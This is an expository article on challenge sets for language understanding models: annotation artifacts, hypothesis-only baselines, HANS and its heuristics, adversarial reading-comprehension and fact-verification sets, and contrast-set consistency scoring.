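# Challenge sets for language understanding models: how they are built, what they measure, and the trade-off with ordinary test accuracy

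## What does an ordinary test set fail to measure?

Natural language understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out what a text means. Researchers compare systems by their accuracy on labelled datasets. They collect many thousands of items with correct answers, train a model on most of them, and count how many of the remaining items, called the ordinary test set, the model gets right. Researchers build a challenge set, by contrast, so that a model relying on a convenient but wrong rule will give wrong answers. Challenge sets became common around 2018, when several research groups found that models could score well on ordinary test sets by using such rules.

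### Tasks, datasets and models

Much of the work on challenge sets concerns natural language inference (NLI). Each NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Entailment here is looser than in logic, because it only requires that a person who reads the premise would take the hypothesis to be true.

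Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, presented the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose 570,152 pairs made it about a hundred times larger than earlier datasets of its type. They showed some 2,500 crowd workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for three new captions each time: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" the instructions gave these examples:

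- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Two years later Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on a wider range of English. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Despite the word "Challenge" in its title, MNLI is an ordinary dataset in that its training and test items came from the same process.

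This literature also covers fact verification, in which a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. In paraphrase identification, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "Flights from New York to Florida", which means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not "Flights from Florida to New York". In reading comprehension, a model finds the words in a passage that answer a question.

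The models in most of the older experiments learned in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained a neural network on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces in each text, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning then turns this general network into a classifier for one task. For MNLI, the researcher joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, adds a single output layer for the three labels, and continues training all the parameters for a few passes over the labelled pairs. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one specialised processor. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% on MNLI, 4.6 points above the previous best.

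### Why a random split keeps the artifacts

An ordinary test set is in-distribution (ID), meaning that its items come from the same source, by the same process, as the training items. Test items from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) uses D for the distribution of input-label pairs (x, y) that a model trains on, and D′ for the different distribution that an OOD test draws from.

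In SNLI and MNLI, no premise occurs in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so a model cannot benefit from having seen a test premise before. But the split does not remove patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. Suppose that workers who needed a false sentence often just added a negation. The word "not" would then occur with contradiction at about the same rate in the training and test items, because a random draw preserves such proportions. A model that had learned "negation means contradiction" would gain accuracy on both. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the name "annotation artifacts" to these links between wording and label, which the writers of a dataset create unintentionally.

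Some artifacts come from the habits of individual writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave a BERT model the identity of each item's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. They then re-split the data so that no worker had written both training and test items. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On MNLI, the differences were small and went in both directions. They recommended having different workers write the training and test items. This would probably help little for MNLI, which had hundreds of workers, because its main artifacts are habits that many of them share.

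### Guessing the label without the premise

The evidence for shared habits comes from the hypothesis-only baseline. A researcher deletes the premise from every item and trains a classifier on the hypotheses and labels. Since the task is to judge a relation between two sentences, a classifier given only one should do no better than always giving the most frequent label. Two groups tried this in 2018 and got much higher scores. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a recurrent neural network typical of NLI systems at the time.

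| Items | Study | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI test, genres seen in training | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI test, other genres | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| SNLI test | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI development, genres seen in training | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |

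The give-away words are what one would expect from a worker with many captions to get through. Entailed hypotheses use generic words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach. Neutral ones add details that the premise leaves open, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" or a reason that starts with "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and also "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph. "Cat" also marks contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length is another clue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the instructions may have prompted some of these patterns. The sample answers quoted above already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

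Poliak and colleagues measured the strength of a cue word w for a label l as

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

that is, the share of hypotheses containing the word that carry the label. For "Nobody" and contradiction the value was 1.00 over 52 occurrences; for "sleeping" it was 0.88 over 108. No single word is frequent enough to explain 67% accuracy, which comes from many small habits added together.

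A model can score well from the hypothesis alone without exploiting an artifact. Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only baseline on ten datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most frequent label. One of the six contained hypotheses stating that a participant in an event was sentient, and the baseline correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign". This is legitimately learned knowledge about the world, but such items still do not test inference from a premise. On the other four datasets, the baseline did no better than guessing the most frequent label, so the task does not inherently allow a model to predict labels from hypotheses alone.

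Machine-written datasets have this problem too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three large language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier then scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets, against 72% on SNLI. A much simpler classifier scored above 60% using only ten words. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs. The models were from 2023 and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, so the figures apply to text generated without quality control.

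Researchers still use the hypothesis-only baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts from a hypothesis-only version of ELECTRA, a later pretrained model. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing, as evidence that it is free of simple artifacts. That check is weaker than the ones from 2018 because it relied on prompting existing language models instead of training a classifier, and a model can't learn a dataset's cues without seeing its hypotheses together with their labels.

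### How the average hides the failures

Any such rule divides a test set in two. On agreeing items the shortcut gives the right label, and on conflicting items it gives the wrong one. If p is the share of agreeing items, then

ordinary accuracy = p × (accuracy on agreeing items) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on conflicting items).

If a shortcut gives the right answer on 95% of test items (p = 0.95) and the wrong answer on the rest, a model that has learned only the shortcut scores 95%. A second model that has learned the task, and is right 93% of the time on both kinds of item, scores 93%. Ordinary accuracy therefore ranks the shortcut model first, although it trails by 93 points on the items where the shortcut fails.

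The small share of conflicting items also limits how much improvement on them can raise ordinary accuracy. Raising accuracy on these items from 0% to 100% adds at most five points overall, and a 5.3-point drop in accuracy on the agreeing items cancels that gain.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their fastText classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested NLI models that were given both sentences. One of them, the Decomposable Attention Model, scored 92.4% on the easy items and 69.4% on the hard ones, a gap of 23 points that its overall accuracy of 84.7% does not show. With p = 0.67, the formula gives nearly the same overall accuracy, 84.8%.

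Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but 69.4% accuracy on the hard items is also far above the zero that a model using only shortcuts would get. Some easy items may also be easy for legitimate reasons. For example, the word "animal" is a cue for entailment, and being a dog does entail being an animal.

Many shortcuts apply to only a few test items, so relying on them affects average accuracy even less. The Quora Question Pairs corpus, a standard paraphrase dataset, has about 400,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted only about 1,000 in which the two questions consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. The rule "same words, same meaning" therefore fails on roughly 200 pairs in the whole corpus. A model that got all of them wrong would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. BERT, fine-tuned on this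 corpus, scored over 90% on it but 33% on new pairs that Zhang and colleagues had built to have high word overlap. About 31% of the new pairs were paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have scored almost as well.

### What makes a test set a challenge set

A challenge set is a test set built so that a model with a suspected shortcut or lack of ability will give wrong answers. If the suspicion is about a shortcut, the set directly measures accuracy on conflicting items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In ordinary test accuracy, these items have a weight of only 1 − p, where p is the share of items on which the shortcut gives the right answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI. Models with high MNLI scores mostly got less than 10% of its conflicting items right. Some authors use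 the term more broadly. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (2021) applies it to any subset of a test set, any systematic change to the inputs and any new data with a different distribution.

Tests of specific abilities are older than neural language models. FraCaS, a suite of inference problems from 1996, covers quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis and other topics in semantics. The *TSNLP* project of the same period valued such suites because they offer systematic coverage and control over the data, which naturally occurring text does not. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses pronouns that a reader can resolve only by thinking about the situation. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", "they" refers to the dogs, but if the sentence ends in "because they are afraid of thieves", "they" refers to the people.

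Challenge sets are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are usually made by taking an item that a model gets right and looking for the smallest change that flips the model's answer without changing the correct label. The change may be a typo or a synonym; *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) replaces words such as "man" with emoji. Failure on such an example shows that the model is sensitive to surface form, but not necessarily that it has learned a shortcut from wording to label. The correct label also needs to be checked after the change, because Wang and colleagues report that a significant portion of supposedly harmless edits either changed it or left human raters in disagreement.

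A natural change of domain can also make a test set out of distribution. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a model fine-tuned on SNLI captions fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 77.9% on MNLI. The drop has many causes, such as longer sentences, new vocabulary and new subjects, so it does not isolate the effect of a shortcut. A shortcut can even keep working in a new domain. MNLI has a test set from five genres that are absent from its training data, and the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues lost only 1.6 points there, as the table above shows. Workers kept the same habits when they wrote about unfamiliar material, so a model could do well on this out-of-distribution test by relying on the same artifacts.

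A test can be hard without being a challenge set. Models may do badly because the items need rare knowledge or because the labels are doubtful, and in those cases a low score doesn't show whether a model has learned any particular rule. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used an algorithm to filter the easy items out of existing test sets. Scores fell as intended, but the filter had kept a disproportionate number of items on which the human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

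## How is a test set built to expose one shortcut?

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test their suspicion that a model trained on MNLI answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Such a model would correctly answer "entailment" for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It would wrongly give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge". MNLI has very few pairs on which the shortcut fails, so they generated 15,000 of them, along with 15,000 on which it works.

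### Three rules that work in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues divide the suspected shortcut into three rules, which they call heuristics. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic accepts any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. A model using the subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, and one using the constituent heuristic accepts any complete phrase or clause in the premise's grammatical structure. Each rule is a special case of the one before it, because every constituent is an unbroken run of words and every such run contains only words from the premise.

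| Heuristic | Agreeing item (entailed) | Conflicting item (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

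To see whether MNLI's training data favors these rules, they counted the pairs in it that support or contradict each one. In the table below, each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it, so each row also counts the pairs in the rows under it.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
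| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The imbalance probably comes from how crowd workers write, since the quickest way to produce a true sentence is to delete words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones.

The 261 contradicting pairs make up 0.07% of MNLI's 392,702 training items, so getting all of them wrong barely lowers a model's training accuracy. About half of them are also weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 pairs the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a second shortcut for these pairs, answering "contradiction" when a negation has disappeared, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

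### From rules to test items

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for agreeing items and five for conflicting ones, and generated 1,000 items from each of the 30. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for nouns (N), verbs (V), prepositions (P) and so on. One of the conflicting templates for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V,

which yields "The lawyer by the actor ran" as a premise and "The actor ran" as a hypothesis. The template settles the label, so nobody has to annotate the items one by one. Items for a broad heuristic never fall under a narrower one. A lexical overlap item, for instance, always has a hypothesis that is not an unbroken run of words from the premise.

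McCoy and colleagues also chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb, and a plausible object for every verb that takes one. If the templates drew freely on English nouns and verbs, they would pair premises such as "The student read the book" with hypotheses such as "The book read the student". A model could reject this hypothesis just because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise.

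The other control prevents models from failing unfairly because they have not learned how a verb is used. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only get this right if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed". McCoy and colleagues therefore kept only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the item depends on.

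HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, instead of MNLI's three, because many conflicting items could be labeled either neutral or contradiction. For example, the premise "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether "The actor helped the judge" is true, which makes the pair neutral. But a reader would normally take the premise to suggest that only the judge helped, so the pair also fits MNLI's loose definition of contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Adding those two labels' scores together instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

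This conversion slightly favours the models on conflicting items, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random would get two thirds of those items right.

### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN takes a grammatical parse of the sentence as input, and BERT was already pretrained. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

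| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Nine of the twelve scores on non-entailed items are below 10%, far worse than guessing. All four models answered "entailment" almost every time, as expected of models that rely on the heuristics.

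BERT's higher scores come from a few templates. It rejected 39% of the false hypotheses that follow from misreading "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" → "The actor saw the doctor". It was also right on about half of the items whose hypothesis repeats a clause introduced by "if" or "unless". It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators".

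These results have held up. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model with ordinary training scores 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed overlap, subsequence and constituent items, averaged over three training runs. The model scores above 97% on the entailed items.

McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT scored 0% on swaps because it cannot tell a subject from an object. The same pretrained model is good at predicting whether a verb agrees with its subject, which requires finding the subject. They consider it more plausible that training on MNLI did not require the model to use this ability. SPINN did somewhat better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the subsequence and constituent items, although all three were trained on the same data. That data must therefore contain some signal against the heuristics, which a model with the right structure can learn.

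### What the human errors rule out

A low score could also mean that the items are too difficult or mislabeled. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowd workers and to three linguists unfamiliar with the project. The linguists agreed with the labels 97% of the time, which is good evidence that the labels are correct. The crowd workers scored 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 participants who missed at least one of ten very easy control items. Crowd workers in an earlier study scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too.

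BERT and the crowd workers differ mainly in how their errors fall across the two labels. The crowd workers got 75% of the entailed items right and 77% of the non-entailed ones, whereas BERT averaged 97% and 12%. Judged on overall accuracy alone, the models would look only moderately worse than people, since BERT's six scores average 55%, 21 points below the crowd workers. Difficult sentences make people err on both labels, but a habit of answering "entailment" produces errors only on non-entailed items, so difficulty alone cannot account for the models' results.

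People sometimes make the misreadings that HANS targets. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin. The subsequence heuristic leads to the same error. Across HANS as a whole, though, crowd workers did not make such misreadings often enough to bias their answers towards entailment.

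### Does retraining remove the heuristic?

To test whether MNLI lacks the evidence against these heuristics, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to its training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four models. BERT and ESIM then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored 90% or more. The Decomposable Attention model reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items. It does not use word order, so it cannot distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

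The effect on MNLI itself was mixed:

| Model | MNLI accuracy before | After adding HANS-like items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4% | 66.0% |

The Decomposable Attention model probably lost the most accuracy because the new training items included nearly identical sets of words with opposite labels. The model could fit them only by relying less on word overlap, which lowers accuracy on MNLI pairs where overlap is a good sign of entailment.

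A perfect score after such training may just mean that the model has memorised 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding six of the templates from training, in five different combinations, and testing on the withheld ones. These are some of BERT's scores:

| Withheld template | Correct answer | MNLI only | MNLI plus the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
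| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |
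| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |

The model learned to reject swaps without seeing any in training, so it had learned something general. But the same training run also left out the "unless" and "because" templates, and the model answered "not entailed" to nearly all items of both, so its perfect score on "unless" doesn't show that it understood the word. The model failed more clearly on passives. When the training data contained only passives with false hypotheses, the model rejected the true ones, so retraining had replaced one shortcut with another. When the data contained only passives with true hypotheses, the model accepted the false ones.

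McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on other researchers' test set, built on comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". HANS contains no such comparisons. After BERT was retrained on all the templates, its accuracy on the non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest that long sentences improved less because HANS sentences are mostly short.

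A year later, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked how little extra training data BERT would need. If BERT already represents grammar but fails to apply it, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and they should also improve its performance on other constructions. If it lacks the grammatical knowledge, it will need many examples of each construction. They used hypotheses from MNLI as premises and swapped the subject and object of each to make a new hypothesis. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled these pairs neutral.

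With 1,215 such pairs, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items rose from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The 28% is higher than the 16% from 2019 because HANS scores vary between training runs. With 405 pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI's size, BERT already scored 100% on HANS swaps. Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the new pairs, for example from 41% to 89% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help.

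Both explanations seem to be partly right. The improvement on other constructions supports the view that BERT had learned grammatical information that it wasn't using, but on passives even the largest set of swaps raised accuracy to only 13%. Because the model had stopped favouring entailment, accuracy also fell on the overlap items where entailment was the correct answer, until it was about the same as on the items where entailment was wrong.

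### Other ways to make the shortcut fail

HANS consists entirely of artificial sentences. Other challenge sets are built by changing, recombining or selecting items from existing data so that a shortcut no longer reliably predicts the correct label.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to passages from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They suspected that models look for a sentence that shares words with the question and take the answer from there. Their procedure has four steps:

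1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names, numbers, nouns and adjectives. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard sentences that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer.

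The added sentence goes at the end of the paragraph and does not change the correct answer. In AddSent, the main version, the program has up to five sentences to choose from for each question and uses the one that lowers the model's score most. Across sixteen models, average F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

Retraining had a weakness similar to the one in HANS. Training one model on paragraphs with added sentences raised its AddSent score from 34.8% to 70.4%. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, against 34.3% without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to avoid the usual fake answers.

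Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to MNLI in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They attached statements that are always true, since these cannot change whether a premise entails a hypothesis. They added "and true is true" to the hypothesis to reduce word overlap, "and false is not true" to introduce a negation, and "and true is true" five times to the premise to make it long. Other tests contain spelling errors, antonyms ("I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story") or arithmetic with quantities.

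In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, the premise "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes the hypothesis "The man is holding an electric guitar". This pair is a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. The two sentences share almost all their words, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment".

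FEVER-Symmetric targets cues in the claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT could classify 61.7% of FEVER claims without any evidence, against 33.3% for guessing, because phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" mostly occur in false claims. For each original pair of claim and evidence they wrote a new pair that states a contrary fact:

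| | Evidence that Tim Roth is English | Evidence that Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor." | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor." | Refutes | Supports |

Every claim and every piece of evidence now occurs once with each label. For any word w in a claim and either label l, p(l | w) = 0.5, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than chance. Schuster and colleagues obtained 956 test pairs from 239 original pairs in this way.

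For PAWS, Zhang and colleagues needed paraphrases and non-paraphrases that share nearly all their words. A program labelled each word in a sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, then swapped words of the same type and kept only the results that a language model rated as fluent. Most swaps change the meaning, as when "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" To get paraphrases, the researchers translated sentences into German and back, which often reorders the words without changing the meaning. They did this only for sentences from Wikipedia because the translation system handled Quora questions badly, so only 31% of the Quora pairs are paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on the Quora part from 33.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the ordinary test set. A model that ignores word order improved only from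 29.0% to 30.0%.

Gururangan and colleagues made MNLI-hard by splitting the MNLI test set into easy and hard items, as they had done with SNLI, and keeping the hard ones. ESIM scored 86.2% on the easy items and 59.3% on the hard ones. The method takes little effort and uses existing natural text, but they warn that selection can create new artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word with the other two labels and makes it a cue for them.

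| Challenge set | Model | Ordinary score | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD (AddSent) | Average of 16 models | 75.4 (F1) | 36.4 (F1) |
| Stress tests, negation | Average of 6 models | 70.5% | 47.2% |
| Breaking NLI | ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| PAWS, Quora part | BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% |
| MNLI-hard | ESIM | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The drops in different rows are not directly comparable because guessing does not give the same accuracy on every test set. FEVER-Symmetric has two balanced labels, so 58.3% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, while 59.3% on MNLI-hard is well above the one third expected there. Researchers later used HANS, MNLI-hard, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS to test debiasing methods, as in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020).

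### Design rules

It is best to state the shortcut before writing items. McCoy and colleagues could predict the answer that each heuristic would give on each template, so the results could have proved them wrong. Naik and colleagues instead began with a model's mistakes. They sorted a sample of 100 and attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation, but found no clear cause for 26%. This method ties the tests to failures that actually occur, but the tests may reflect the quirks of one model. MNLI-hard is based on a general suspicion that something in the hypothesis reveals the label, not on a specific rule, so a low score on it is harder to interpret.

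A test set should include both items that agree with the shortcut and items that conflict with it. In Breaking NLI, 7,164 of the 8,193 items are contradictions, so a program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%. That is higher than the score of any system Glockner and colleagues tested, including one that looks up word relations in a dictionary database (85.8%). The set exposes models that favour entailment, but a model that favours contradiction would score well on it. Glockner and colleagues advise using it only alongside the original test set. The antonym stress test has the same problem, because its intended label is always contradiction.

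Having both kinds of item helps only if their scores are reported separately. On HANS as a whole, a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%, and so does one that guesses. This matters for large language models, which researchers usually test by prompting. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored only slightly above 50% on HANS without examples in the prompt, and attributes this to the model's built-in bias toward certain answers. Adding examples to the prompt improved the score greatly. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in models of up to 405 billion parameters. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) separates the three heuristics, with 3,000 HANS items for each.

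The builders of a test set need to rule out other explanations for failure. Glockner and colleagues used only replacement words that occur in SNLI's training data, so a model could not fail because a word was new to it. ESIM's accuracy varied with how often a pair of words had appeared in the training data's contradictions, from 40.2% for pairs that never appeared there to 98.5% for pairs that appeared at least 100 times. Jia and Liang checked where wrong answers came from, and in 96.6% of the failures they analysed, the model had picked its answer from the added sentence.

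In the negation stress test, adding "and false is not true" to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average. Naik and colleagues concluded that the extra words did more harm than the negation, by making the hypothesis less similar to the premise. If the models had been treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, they should have answered "contradiction" more often, but they answered "neutral" more often. Adding "and true is true", which has no negation, still lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

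A model might fail on FEVER-Symmetric for a reason other than relying on phrases in the claim. Much of the test set's new evidence is false in the real world, such as the statement that Tim Roth is American. A model that learned facts about Roth in pretraining might answer from those facts instead of the evidence, which is also a fault.

People need to check the labels, because automatic changes do not always have the intended effect. Zhang and colleagues had five people judge each PAWS pair and kept it only if at least four agreed. Schuster and colleagues had two people label 285 of their pairs, and these labels matched the intended ones in 94% of cases. Annotators confirmed only 86 of 100 sampled labels in the antonym stress test, but the best model scored 36.4%, so wrong labels explain only a small part of its errors.

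People must also take the same test as the models. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% on AddSent, but AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of each question, which gives anyone answering more chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, human F1 was 89.2%, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely scored between 39.0% and 46.9%.

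## What do small edits to existing test items reveal?

A contrast set is built by making small changes to ordinary test items so that their correct labels change, then checking whether a model gets both versions of each item right. McCoy and colleagues had to guess which rule models were using before they could build HANS, but a contrast set doesn't depend on such a guess. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tried this method on ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one of them, the model has to put two events in order. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", the picking came before the progression. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order.

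A small edit leaves most of the wording in place, including any artifacts. If the edit changes the correct answer, a model that relies on the unchanged words will give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers rewrite SNLI premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 69.0% on the original test items and 15.4% on the rewritten ones, because the cues in the hypotheses now pointed to the wrong labels.

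### Scoring the group

Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around a test item x as the set of all nearby inputs together with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

Here y′ is the correct label of x′, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as near. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually one in which y′ differs from the label of x. There is no agreed distance d for text, so experts judge what counts as a small change. A model passes C(x) if its prediction equals y′ for every pair in it. Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets that a model passes, with the original item included in each set.

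Suppose a test has four original items with three edits each, and a model answers as follows:

| Group | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | All right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right | no |

The model gets 13 of the 16 items right (81%), including all four originals, but its consistency is 25%. If its three errors had all been in group 2, its consistency would have been 75% with the same item accuracy.

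Consistency also depends on group size. A model with a 90% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, would pass 81% of groups of two (0.9²) but only about 53% of groups of six (0.9⁶).

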